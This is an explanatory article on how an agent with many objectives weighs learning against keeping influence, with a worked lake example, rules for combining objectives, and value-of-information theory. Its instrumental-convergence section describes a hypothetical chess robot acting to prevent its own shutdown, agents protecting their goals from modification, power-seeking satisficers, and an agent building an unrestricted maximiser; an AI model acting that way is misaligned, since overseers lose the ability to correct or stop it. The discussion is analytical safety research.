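# How an agent with many objectives can weigh learning against keeping future influence

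## The problem and the terms it needs

In decision theory and the study of artificial agents, an agent faces a trade-off between learning and future influence when it learns about something by acting on it, and the most informative action might also destroy the thing or put it out of reach. For example, an engineer can load a beam until it snaps and learn exactly how strong it was, or load it lightly and keep the beam but learn only that it holds a light load. The decision gets harder when the agent has many objectives, because a test that serves one can put all the others at risk.

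Curators routinely face this choice. A NASA conservation plan (2024) divides the material that the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft brought back from the asteroid Bennu into a share for research now and a share for later scientists. NASA committed to preserving at least 70% of the 121.6-gram sample, about 85 grams, for further research, including by future generations. Archaeologists have the same difficulty with old animal bones, because radiocarbon dating and genetic analysis use up part of the bone. Under the professional protocols quoted in *Not a limitless resource*, they should weigh the likely benefit against the loss of material, and consider whether they could get the information later or without destroying anything.

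*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) reduces the choice to a toy machine with buttons, a display, and an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup, the agent chooses one of two permanent modes. In inspection mode, the machine reports whether the alarm will ever ring, then permanently turns off the display. In play mode, the display keeps responding to the buttons, but the agent gets no report. It can only listen for the alarm, and until the alarm rings, the agent can't tell whether it will ring later or never. The agent therefore gives up either the report or the use of the display. Inspection is less harsh than a destructive test, since the agent can still hear the alarm.

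Machine-learning researchers study a milder, related problem called exploration versus exploitation, in which an agent chooses between trying an unfamiliar option and using the best one known so far. Exploring usually means forgoing some reward in the meantime, but all the options remain available afterwards. Control engineers study dual control, which means controlling a system well while also experimenting on it to control it better later. The present problem differs because the experiment can permanently remove options.

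### Basic terms

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes, to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A person, a water company and a computer program can all be agents. The system is the part of the world that the agent learns about and acts on.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as a mapping from states to actions, which is enough when the agent can see what state the system is in. When there is something left to learn, the agent cannot see the state, so its policy must choose actions based on what it has done and observed so far, which is how Viteri and colleagues define the term. For example, "Take a sample, then apply treatment A if it comes back clean and treatment B if it does not" is a single policy. Because such a policy includes a response to each possible result, the agent can work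 out what a test is worth before running it.

An objective is anything the agent counts for or against an outcome; some writers prefer the word "desideratum". Most agents of any interest have several. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a chess-playing robot whose owners would also like it to play checkers, so that it has to decide how much each game counts. A utility function settles this by attaching a number to every outcome, higher for more desirable ones. Outcomes are usually uncertain when the agent acts, so it needs an average. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes:

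EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × u(outcome)

Suppose the robot assigns a utility of 1 to a game of chess and 0.5 to a game of checkers. A guaranteed game of chess has an expected utility of 1. A 60% chance of playing both games and a 40% chance of playing neither has an expected utility of 0.6 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.9. A robot that maximises expected utility therefore chooses the guaranteed game of chess.

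Omohundro argues that an agent which does not behave this way will waste resources by its own standards. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in circles, spending time and energy without ending up better off. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is sceptical of a popular extension of this argument, which holds that any sufficiently optimised agent must fit the expected-utility model because other agents suffer sure losses. Tarsney still adopts the model because it is the standard assumption in the field. The model concerns how an agent reasons from ends to means and does not restrict the ends, so an agent can maximise expected utility whether it values fish or paperclips.

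A bit, the unit of information, is the uncertainty in a question with two equally probable answers, such as the result of a fair coin toss. More generally, the uncertainty in a set of possibilities with probabilities p is their entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p. If one of two answers has a probability of 90%, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, and if the agent already knows the answer, the entropy is zero. The information gain from an action is the fall in entropy that the agent can expect from it.

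Bits measure how much an agent learns, but not whether what it learns is useful. The value of information measures usefulness as the expected improvement in the agent's later decisions, judged by its own objectives. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, notes two consequences of the standard definition. The value of information is never negative, and it is zero for a fact that could not change any decision the agent will ever make. Both hold only under idealised conditions (for example, the agent must not value knowledge or ignorance for its own sake). They also leave out what it takes to get the information. Getting it may take time or money, or destroy the thing being tested, and an agent can reasonably prefer to know less if the loss is great enough.

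A query is an action the agent takes to learn about the system. Influence is the agent's ability to change what happens to the system. Access is its ability to keep querying and influencing the system later. Influence and access often go together, but an agent can have influence now without access later. For example, a surveyor whose permit expires at midnight can dig anywhere on the site today but nowhere tomorrow. An irreversible action permanently removes some of the agent's options. Both startup choices on the alarm machine are irreversible, because an agent that inspects can never get the display back and an agent that plays can never go back for the report.

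### The instrumental convergence thesis

Another reason to study this choice is an argument about what artificial agents will do by default. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share a set of "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include improving themselves, making their goals explicit as a utility function, protecting that function from modification, protecting themselves, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently.

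The chess robot has a utility function that counts games of chess, and it can predict that it will play none without power. Any action that lets someone switch it off therefore scores very low, which gives the robot a reason to prevent being switched off even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that a nine-year-old nephew could follow this reasoning but that adult audiences had fought it furiously.

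Bostrom gave the idea the name and wording that most later authors use. An instrumental value is something worth having for the sake of something else, and a final goal is something the agent values for itself. According to the thesis, attaining any of several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, whichever of many possible goals it has and in many different circumstances. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those values. The paper discusses five kinds: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals as they are), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull, and people can share an instrumental goal, such as filing a tax return, that hardly any of them feel driven to pursue.

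Bostrom includes information in this list under cognitive enhancement, on the ground that better-informed agents make better decisions. Keeping options open is not one of the five goals, but later writers added it. Tarsney names both information and open options among the convergent goals that people have proposed, and observes that the concept of power plays little explicit part in the papers by Omohundro and Bostrom. In the formal power-seeking theorems that followed, keeping options open counts as conducive to power, according to Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

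In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested Bostrom's list by imagining an agent with randomly drawn desires and asking which choices those desires would tend to favour. Gallow found a bias towards choices that leave the agent more choices later, but none towards cognitive enhancement, the heading that covers information. On this analysis, keeping choices open, a late addition to the list, has better support than cognitive enhancement, an original entry.

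A strong test gives the agent information but puts its access to the system at risk, and both are useful for many goals. The instrumental convergence thesis gives the agent a reason to pursue each, but no way to weigh one against the other. Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing how it would use the information, how it would use the access, and how likely the test is to end that access.

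The wording of the thesis leaves a gap at the same place, between what would be useful to an agent and what the agent will pursue. Gallow and Thorstad both draw this distinction. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, but Gallow does not value the money above the time it would take to get it, and the attempt might fail anyway. Whether an agent pursues something useful depends on what the agent must give up, the odds of success and what else it could be doing. Destructive testing is an especially clear example of such a sacrifice, because the agent gives up one convergent means to gain another.

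Bostrom's formula refers to "the agent's goal", in the singular, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects more generally that scenarios of instrumental convergence tend to picture an agent with one overriding goal. An agent with twenty objectives can formally be described as having one goal, which is to maximize its utility function, but this doesn't settle whether having twenty objectives makes it more or less inclined to seek power. More objectives could give it more uses for influence, but also more things that a grab for influence would damage.

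### The lake

A small numerical example makes these quantities easier to follow. The lake is invented, and the numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic.

An automatic manager looks after a lake that is equally likely to be robust or fragile. The manager will apply one of two treatments to the water, one suited to a robust lake and the other to a fragile one. The treatment scores 1 if it matches the lake's state and 0 if it does not, and a mismatch does no other harm.

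Before treating the lake, the manager can query its state. A gentle sample, such as a few bottles of water from the shore, does no damage and indicates the correct state 3 times in 4, whichever state that is. A hard test, such as a deliberate shock to the whole lake, reveals the state for certain but destroys the lake with probability 0.2. A destroyed lake scores 0 on everything, including the treatment.

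| Query | Chance that it indicates the true state | Chance that the lake survives |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle sample | 0.75 | 1 |
| Hard test | 1 | 0.8 |

The manager has four other objectives: fish, drinking water, flood storage and recreation. Each scores 1 if the lake survives and 0 if it does not. The treatment has a weight of 1 and each of the other four has a weight of 0.5, where a weight is the number by which the manager multiplies a score before adding it to the rest. Written out, with one letter for each score, the utility function is

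u = T + 0.5 × (F + D + S + R)

where T stands for the treatment, F for fish, D for drinking water, S for flood storage and R for recreation. The best possible outcome is worth 3. A living lake with the wrong treatment is worth 2, and a dead lake is worth 0. The manager picks one programme of testing, carries it out, and then treats the lake if there is still a lake to treat. It knows all of these numbers from the start; the only thing it does not know about the lake is the state.

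In the terms above, the lake is the system, and the manager begins with 1 bit of uncertainty about it. The hard test is a query that removes the whole bit but puts access at risk. The manager uses its influence to treat the lake, and treatment is the only objective that knowing the state helps with. The fish do equally well in a robust lake and a fragile one, as long as the lake is there. The manager's refusal of the hard test isn't enough to tell an outside observer whether it is protecting its own access or the fish, because keeping the lake alive does both.

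The example is simplified in several ways. A hard test would be more likely to kill a real fragile lake than a robust one, but the example sets the risk at 0.2 in both states. Real objectives can be met to different degrees, and a shock that kills the fish may not affect flood storage. The example also includes only one treatment, so the manager has no use for access after treating the lake.

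## Combining many objectives into one choice

The lake manager's utility function multiplies five scores by fixed weights and adds the results. Designers of artificial agents often combine objectives this way, but other reasonable rules exist, and some lead the manager to the opposite choice.

The rules start from the expected score of each objective. One gentle sample gives 0.75 for the treatment and 1 for each of the other four objectives. The hard test gives 0.8 for all five, because every score then depends only on whether the lake survives. Below, J with a subscript is the expected score of one objective under a given policy.

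Much of the work on these rules comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, traditionally a single number at each step. *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2018) observed that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for AI all require weighing several factors that may conflict. According to *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a growing number of researchers have since given each aspect of the task its own reward, hoping to produce behaviour that a single reward could not.

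### Pareto dominance

One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For two policies A and B:

A dominates B if Jᵢ(A) ≥ Jᵢ(B) for every i, and Jᵢ(A) > Jᵢ(B) for at least one i

An agent that wants more of every score has no reason to pick a dominated option. The undominated options make up the Pareto front.

Neither of the manager's two queries dominates the other, because the hard test is 0.05 ahead on the treatment and 0.2 behind on everything else. Dominance becomes rarer as the number of objectives grows, because an option that leads on even one objective can't be dominated. If two options differed on every objective and a fair coin decided which was ahead on each, one would dominate the other 1 time in 16 with five objectives, and about 1 time in 500,000 with twenty.

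Sometimes one option is best on every objective. Suppose the manager can take three gentle samples, with independent errors, and follow the majority result. All three are right with probability 0.75³ = 0.421875, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, which is also 0.421875. The treatment score therefore rises to 0.84375, and the lake is still certain to survive. Three gentle samples beat the hard test on every objective, so the manager doesn't have to decide how much the fish are worth. The rules below are for cases where no such option exists, so we assume for now that the manager has time for only one query.

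### Weighted sums

The weighted sum is

V = Σ wᵢ Jᵢ

With the manager's weights, the gentle sample scores 0.75 + 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 2.75 and the hard test scores 0.8 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4, so the manager takes the sample. The rule is easy to compute and takes account of every objective, and in some cases it is clearly right. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of goods that the agent can buy and sell on an open market, where the weights are the prices.

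Elsewhere the weights are hard to choose. Hayes and colleagues describe a "semi-blind" process in which engineers guess some weights, run the agent, look at what it does and guess again. The agent's behaviour may not change in proportion to the weights. On the lake, raising the treatment's weight from 1 to 7 changes nothing, but raising it from 7 to 9 makes the manager accept a 20% chance of destroying the lake, because the two queries tie at a weight of 8. Hayes and colleagues also cite two studies of a mechanical clutch that had to engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining speed and smoothness, and some of its policies were better than the first study's.

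A weighted sum can also rule out a compromise whatever the weights. Suppose the manager has a medium probe that indicates the right state 90% of the time and destroys the lake 15% of the time. It scores 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 on the treatment and 0.85 on each of the other four objectives. It beats the gentle sample only if the treatment weight is more than ten times their combined weight, and it beats the hard test only if the treatment weight is less than about 1.4 times their combined weight. No weights meet both conditions, so the probe never wins, even though neither of the other queries dominates it. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, cited this limitation in reply to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who had proposed that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence.

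The limitation matters less if the agent may choose at random. A manager that runs the hard test 30% of the time and takes the gentle sample otherwise gets the same 0.765 on the treatment and 0.94 on everything else, which beats the medium probe. But random choice is not always acceptable. Hayes and colleagues say that a reservoir operator should not consider a policy that might open the gates and drain the reservoir, however good its other outcomes.

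Other critics object that a weighted sum allows every objective to be traded against the others. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) uses the term "boundary trading" for the failure in which a system treats a value meant as an absolute limit as one more weight. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes the related complaint that when safety and helpfulness compete inside one sum, training a language model for more safety often makes it less helpful. Any rule has to give something up when two objectives really conflict, so this second complaint counts against the weighted sum only where another rule would produce a better compromise.

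### Strict priority and hard limits

Under a strict priority order, the agent compares options on the most important objective and looks at the next one only to break a tie. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define it formally:

A beats B if, for some i, Jᵢ(A) > Jᵢ(B) and Jₖ(A) = Jₖ(B) for every k < i

The manager runs the hard test if the treatment ranks first, since 0.8 is more than 0.75, and takes the gentle sample if the fish rank first. The rule needs no weights, and no gain on a lower-ranked objective can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. Some designs for agents that accept human correction rely on this second property.

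The same property makes the rule extreme. If the hard test destroyed the lake 24.99% of the time, it would still score 0.7501 on the treatment, and the manager would still run it, accepting that risk for an improvement of 0.0001. Lower-priority objectives count only when scores tie exactly, which almost never happens when scores can take any value.

A hard limit is more moderate. The agent maximises one thing, subject to another staying above a threshold:

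maximise J₂ subject to J₁ ≥ c

If the chance of collapse may not exceed 5%, the manager must rule out the hard test and take the gentle sample. No gain in the treatment score can justify exceeding the limit, but risk below it doesn't count against an option. The limit only partly answers the complaint about boundary trading, since the manager may still accept up to a 5% chance of collapse.

A 5% limit on the risk of destroying the lake rules out a test with a 5.1% risk, however much more it would reveal than a test with a 5% risk. A limit on each action also does little to protect the lake over time. Ten tests that each carry a 4% risk all meet the limit, but together they destroy the lake with probability 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. The limit should therefore apply to the whole programme of testing. The designer also has to specify what the agent does when no option meets the limit. In Skalse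 and Abate's version, the agent gets as close to the limit as it can and ignores the other objective.

If every objective has a threshold, the agent can count how many thresholds each option reaches. If every threshold is 0.78, the gentle sample reaches four and the hard test reaches all five, so the manager runs the hard test. Three gentle samples would also reach all five, so they would tie with the hard test even though they beat it on every objective.

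### The best worst score

Another rule looks only at each option's weakest objective:

maximise the smallest Jᵢ

The gentle sample's weakest score is 0.75 and the hard test's is 0.8, so the manager runs the hard test. That choice gives up 0.2 on each of four objectives to gain 0.05 on the fifth. The result also depends on the scales. If the manager multiplies each score by its weight first, the weakest scores become 0.5 for the gentle sample and 0.4 for the hard test, so the manager takes the gentle sample instead. Before the manager can use this rule, someone has to decide that a correct treatment and a living fish population both deserve a score of 1.

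The rule makes more sense when each score belongs to a different group of people and the aim is to leave no group badly off. Researchers have used it to train language models on the preferences of several groups. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) connects this to Blackwell's theorem about steering a list of average payoffs towards a target set. The theorem guarantees that the averages approach the set if the set is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and the agent always finds the exact best response. Training a large neural network does not meet these conditions, so the guarantee does not apply to deployed models.

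### Diminishing returns and "enough is enough"

Between the weighted sum and the worst score lie rules in which each extra unit of a score adds less than the one before. In mathematical terms, the agent passes each score through a concave function f, such as a square root, before adding:

V = Σ wᵢ f(Jᵢ)

With square roots, the gentle sample scores √0.75 + 2 ≈ 2.87 and the hard test scores 3 × √0.8 ≈ 2.68, so the manager chooses the gentle sample.

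SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximise, led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, suggests borrowing a family of formulas from economics to limit trade-offs between safety measures. A version for the lake's scores is

V = (Σ wᵢ Jᵢʳ / Σ wᵢ)^(1/r)

At r = 1 this is the weighted average. As r falls, low scores count for more, and in the limit only the lowest counts. On the lake, the choice switches to the hard test only when r falls to about −17, which is very close to using the lowest score alone. Ordinary degrees of concavity lead to the same choice as the weighted average.

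According to *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), concave rules appeal to designers because they can express fairness or caution about risk, but they are harder to learn. An agent has to estimate its average scores from a limited number of trials, and when it puts a noisy estimate through a curved function, the errors above and below the true value do not cancel. The paper corrects this with a sampling method that imitates very large batches of trials with few extra samples. The number of samples needed to get within ε of the best policy grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many. The paper gives the first proof that standard policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy by small adjustments, can reach the optimal rate on such problems.

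A designer must also decide whether to apply the curve to average scores over many runs or to the scores within each run. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days can make up for late ones and only the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each day has to go well by itself. Suppose a drought lets the lake manager save either the fish or the drinking water, but not both. If it tosses a coin, each has an expected score of 0.5, and the square-root rule applied to averages gives √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41 (with equal weights), against 1 for always saving the fish. The rule therefore favors the coin toss as the more balanced policy, even though the manager completely loses either the fish or the drinking water in every drought.

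*AETDICE* (2026) lets the designer use both kinds of curve, one within each run and one on the averages across runs. In one experiment, a simulated walking robot earned rewards for moving in two directions. Because the first curve favoured specialising and the second favoured balance, the robot learned to move in one direction in each run and to cover both over many runs. This is fine for a robot that gets many attempts, but a manager with one lake needs the balance within a single run.

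Some objectives have a level at which more becomes harmful. People who live around a lake want the water neither too low nor too high. Homeostatic designs, which take their name from the way a body regulates its temperature, penalise distance from a target x* in both directions:

penalty = Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) describes agents that are rewarded for reducing this kind of distance. Because deviations are squared, one level that is two metres off adds 4, while two levels that are each one metre off add 2 in total, so the agent tends to deal with the worst deviation first. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024, revised 2025) presents test environments for agents with homeostatic objectives and for agents with objectives that have diminishing returns. The environments are meant to catch failures such as maximising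 something that has a healthy upper limit, or pursuing one objective to the detriment of the others.

An agent with a target level still has reason to seek information and control. The expected squared distance from the target equals the squared distance between the average level and the target, plus the variance, which measures how widely the level might differ from its average. A manager whose best estimate of the water level is exactly on target can therefore still improve its expected score by measuring the water and correcting the level.

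### Aspiration levels

An agent can also aim for enough of each objective instead of maximising any of them. The economist Reinhard Selten described decision-makers who set an aspiration level for each goal and adjust the levels as they go. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) recounts an experiment by Rosenfeld and Kraus in which computer science students wrote programs for a search problem with a known best strategy. Some students were told to maximise utility and others to copy their own way of searching. The two sets of programs did not differ significantly. Selten's theory does not specify where the first aspiration levels come from. The designer of an engineered agent can set them, but must then know how much of each objective is enough, which can be as hard as choosing weights.

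Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, turned aspirations into an algorithm as part of Heitzig's programme. The user gives the agent a set of acceptable results, and the agent looks for a policy whose expected results fall inside the set:

choose a policy with (J₁, …, Jₙ) in the aspiration set

Someone might order ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at an average price of no more than one euro each. This order is an aspiration set over three quantities: apples, oranges and cost.

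When only one quantity matters, the agent works backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach from each state. Any target between the two is feasible. At each step, the agent either takes an action that fits the target or randomises between one that would undershoot it and one that would overshoot it, so that the average meets the target. It then adjusts the target for the next step. In SatisfIA's example, a market sells apples in packs of three and the agent can buy one pack or two. To get five apples on average, it buys one pack a third of the time and two packs two-thirds of the time.

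When there are several quantities, the agent finds one more reference policy than there are quantities, chosen so that the policies' expected results surround a point in the aspiration set. As it acts, it shifts and shrinks the set to keep it feasible. Dima and colleagues prove that if the original set is feasible, the expected results will fall within it. The proof assumes that the agent has a correct model of a finite world, can observe the world's state, and never returns to an earlier state.

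Aiming for a set amount on average differs from satisficing, which means accepting anything above a threshold. A satisficer that wants at least five apples may still buy every apple in the market, but an agent that wants five on average may not. It also differs from quantilizing, which means choosing at random from the top few per cent of an ordinary range of actions.

Usually only a few policies maximise a score, but many satisfy an aspiration, so an aspiration-based agent can use other criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring policies that gain information, stay close to a default policy, and avoid states from which the agent could make the world very unpredictable. The agent can then take account of both learning and restraint without giving either a weight in its main goal.

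Most of the objections come from SatisfIA itself. The first, a serious one, is that the guarantee covers only the average, so it permits an occasional disaster. Suppose the manager must treat the lake correctly with probability at least 0.75 and destroy it with probability at most 0.05. One gentle sample meets both requirements, but so does running the hard test one time in four and taking the gentle sample otherwise, which treats the lake correctly with probability 0.7625 and destroys it with probability exactly 0.05. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that must restore the pre-industrial climate and randomises between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with odds that give the right average temperature.

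The secondary criteria are supposed to prevent this, but simple ones fail. SatisfIA considers an agent that needs fourteen apples within a week and can harvest at most six a day. One criterion against extreme targets makes it harvest at the maximum rate for the first two days. A similar criterion against extreme harvests makes it do nothing for four days and then rush. Neither criterion accounts for what the agent will have to do after the next step. Criteria that cover more steps may do better, but any combination of them might leave something out, so SatisfIA advises against strictly minimising the combination.

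An aspiration-based agent might also get others to do the maximising, for example by building a second agent without its restrictions. A ban on causing others to maximise is outside the SatisfIA project's current scope. Being content with "enough" does not by itself rule out power-seeking either, since there is a proof that satisficing agents can seek power.

### The rules side by side

The table applies each rule to the lake. The aspiration set is the one from the example above.

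| Rule | One gentle sample | Hard test | Choice between the two | Three gentle samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2.75 | 2.4 | Gentle | 2.84 |
| Strict order, treatment first | 0.75 | 0.8 | Hard | 0.84 |
| Treatment score, with a 5% limit on collapse | 0.75 | Ruled out | Gentle | 0.84 |
| Best worst score | 0.75 | 0.8 | Hard | 0.84 |
| Square roots | 2.87 | 2.68 | Gentle | 2.92 |
| Aspiration set | Acceptable | Not acceptable | Gentle | Acceptable |

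If three gentle samples are available, the first five rules all select them. An aspiration-based manager might still take only one, because one is enough to meet its aspirations, and so choose a dominated option. If the scores are accurate, the manager loses almost 0.1 of expected treatment score and gains nothing in return. But if the scores leave out something important, a manager that doesn't maximize them may do less damage.

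### When one utility function is enough

An agent with fixed weights is equivalent to an agent with a single utility function. The weighted sum of the expected scores equals the expected value of the weighted sum, so the manager makes the same choices as an agent whose only goal is to maximise u. Any argument about expected-utility maximisers, including arguments for instrumental convergence, therefore applies to the manager however many objectives it has.

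Skalse and Abate proved a result in the other direction for agents whose reward at each step depends only on the current state and action. If a rule for combining several such rewards ranks all policies the same way as some single reward, then a fixed weighting of the original rewards also gives that ranking. Except in trivial cases, no single reward gives the same ranking as a rule that uses strict orders, hard limits, threshold counts or maximizing the worst score. Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining a group's preferences.

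The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies. For any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, a single reward can make it optimal. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because agents in complicated environments rarely find the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. They found a similar obstacle for instructions such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". Whether an agent obeys this depends on what it could have done as well as what it did, and a single step-by-step reward usually can't express that. An objective to preserve access is an instruction of this kind.

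A step-by-step reward can express fewer preferences than a utility function over whole outcomes. For example, a manager that values the square root of the fish population at the end of the year has an ordinary utility function but may have no equivalent step-by-step reward. An agent can therefore apply a concave score within each run and still maximise expected utility, but not if it applies the concave score to averages over runs. In the drought, the manager strictly preferred a coin toss between saving the fish and saving the drinking water to saving either for certain. An expected-utility maximiser never does this, because it values a coin toss at the average of the two results, which cannot be higher than both.

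No utility function can represent a strict order over continuous scores. Suppose one existed for an order that puts treatment first and fish second. For each treatment score, there would be a gap between the function's value with no fish and its value with plenty. The gaps for different treatment scores could not overlap, since a higher treatment score must always win. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction that is in no other gap. But there are more possible treatment scores than fractions, so no such function exists. A utility function does exist when the list of options is short. For example, a treatment weight above 8 gives the same choice as the strict order between the manager's two queries.

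The remaining case is an agent with incomplete preferences, which ranks some pairs of options but not others. For example, a manager that follows only Pareto dominance has no preference between the gentle sample and the hard test. If a better bottle makes the gentle sample right 76% of the time, the manager prefers the new sample to the old one but still has no preference between the new sample and the hard test. This lack of preference differs from indifference. An agent with a single utility function has no preference between two options only when they have equal utility, so the slightest improvement to one would make the agent prefer it.

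Such an agent needs another way to choose. Hayes and colleagues recommend leaving the choice to people when it affects many of them. For example, an agent managing a reservoir would find the best available compromises between irrigation, flood risk and the other objectives, and a local council or government would pick one.

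## Measuring what an action teaches and what influence it leaves

The lake manager has to work out what each query will teach it and what it will still be able to do afterwards, whichever rule it uses to combine its objectives. Researchers usually measure both in bits, which makes them easy to compare and add, but a bit of either can be very useful to the manager or not useful at all.

### Information gain and the value of information

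Let θ be the unknown state of the system and o a possible result of a query q. The information gain, or expected fall in entropy, is

IG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(o | q) × H(θ | o)

This is also the mutual information between the state and the result, written I(θ; o). It is symmetric, so the result carries as much information about the state as the state does about the result.

After one gentle sample, the manager is 75% confident in one of the two states. A 75–25 split has an entropy of 0.811 bits, so the sample removes 0.189 bits of the manager's initial 1 bit of uncertainty. Three gentle samples all agree with probability 0.4375, and the manager is then about 96% confident, with 0.222 bits of uncertainty left. Otherwise they split two to one, and the manager is 75% confident, as after a single sample. The average remaining entropy is 0.554 bits, so three samples provide an average of 0.446 bits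 of information, compared with 1 bit from the hard test.

The value of information compares the best the agent can do after seeing the result with the best it can do now:

VOI(q) = Σ P(o | q) × max EU(action | o) − max EU(action)

Without any test, the manager picks the right treatment half the time and expects 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. If it already knew the lake's state, it would expect 3, so complete information is worth 0.5. The hard test provides complete information, but its risk to the lake lowers the expected value by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

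| Query | Information gain (bits) | Expected utility | Change from not testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| One gentle sample | 0.189 | 2.75 | +0.25 |
| Two gentle samples | 0.332 | 2.75 | +0.25 |
| Three gentle samples | 0.446 | 2.84 | +0.34 |
| Hard test | 1 | 2.4 | −0.1 |

The manager learns more than twice as much from the hard test as from three gentle samples, but the hard test leads to a worse result than not testing at all.

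The two measures differ even for the harmless queries. A second gentle sample gains another 0.143 bits but does not raise expected utility. If it agrees with the first, the manager keeps its choice, and if it disagrees, the manager returns to even odds, where both treatments are equally good. The third sample gains fewer bits than the second, but it breaks those ties and raises expected utility by 0.09. If taking each sample reduced utility slightly, a manager that considered samples one at a time would stop after the first, because the second is useful only in combination with the third.

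An action can also gain bits by answering a question that doesn't matter. If the number of pebbles on the shore were equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,024, counting them would give the manager 10 bits but wouldn't change how the manager treats the lake.

An agent that acts many times needs a version of the value of information that covers its whole future. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, split the value of an agent's situation into two parts. Let V(s, h) be the total reward that an ideal planner expects from physical state s after seeing history h, and let h₀ be the empty history. Then

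V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀)

The part in brackets is the value of the information collected so far. The last term, which they call the value of opportunity, is what the physical state would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing. Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food in the area, but one time in ten there is something better nearby. The caterpillar can eat where it is or spend energy inspecting a neighbouring bush. If it cares enough about later meals, it should inspect the bush, because it can stay there if it finds food and return to the weed if it doesn't. Inspecting would be much less worthwhile if it couldn't return.

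In this version, a particular history can have a negative value, because bad news lowers what the agent can expect. But the average over everything the agent might learn is guaranteed not to be negative under certain conditions.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers expected utility. The proof is short. An agent that looks at the result of a query can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway, and on average this works out exactly as well as not looking. Choosing the best action for each result must do at least as well:

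Σ P(o) × max EU(action | o) ≥ max Σ P(o) × EU(action | o) = max EU(action)

The left side is strictly greater unless one action is best whatever the result. For the second gentle sample, the treatment that the first sample favoured is always among the best choices, so the two sides are equal.

The theorem holds only if getting the information uses no resources and every action that was available before is still available afterwards, with the same effects. The hard test violates both conditions, so it can lower expected utility without contradicting the theorem. Looking at the information must also not change how other people behave. A company that reads a rival's secret bid can end up worse off if the rival finds out and withdraws from the deal.

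The other conditions are that the agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and maximises expected utility with the same utility function before and after the update. Some rules for combining objectives don't meet these conditions. The manager that applied square roots to average scores, and so preferred to toss a coin in the drought, would rather toss again once it sees how the coin landed, because a new toss scores 1.41 and acting on the old one scores 1. It therefore has a reason to let a machine act on the result before it can look.

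### The noisy TV

Information gain is hard to compute for a complicated system, because the agent must track every way the system might work. Designers often reward surprise instead, meaning observations to which the agent's model assigned low probability. The usual counterexample is a television that changes channels at random. Lidayan and colleagues describe how an agent rewarded for unpredictable observations can get stuck in front of the television, because the agent can never learn to predict the next picture.

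Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, proved a formula that explains the failure. For an agent whose predictions are those of a perfect Bayesian,

expected surprise = I(o; θ) + H(o | θ)

The first term is the information gain. The second is noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how the system worked. Before a gentle sample, the manager considers both readings equally likely, so it expects 1 bit of surprise. Of this, 0.189 bits is information about the lake and 0.811 bits is noise in the sample. Suppose a broken gauge displays a random number from 1 to 256. Each reading brings 8 bits of surprise and no information. A manager that seeks surprise prefers the gauge to any test of the lake, and it keeps preferring the gauge because the readings never become more predictable.

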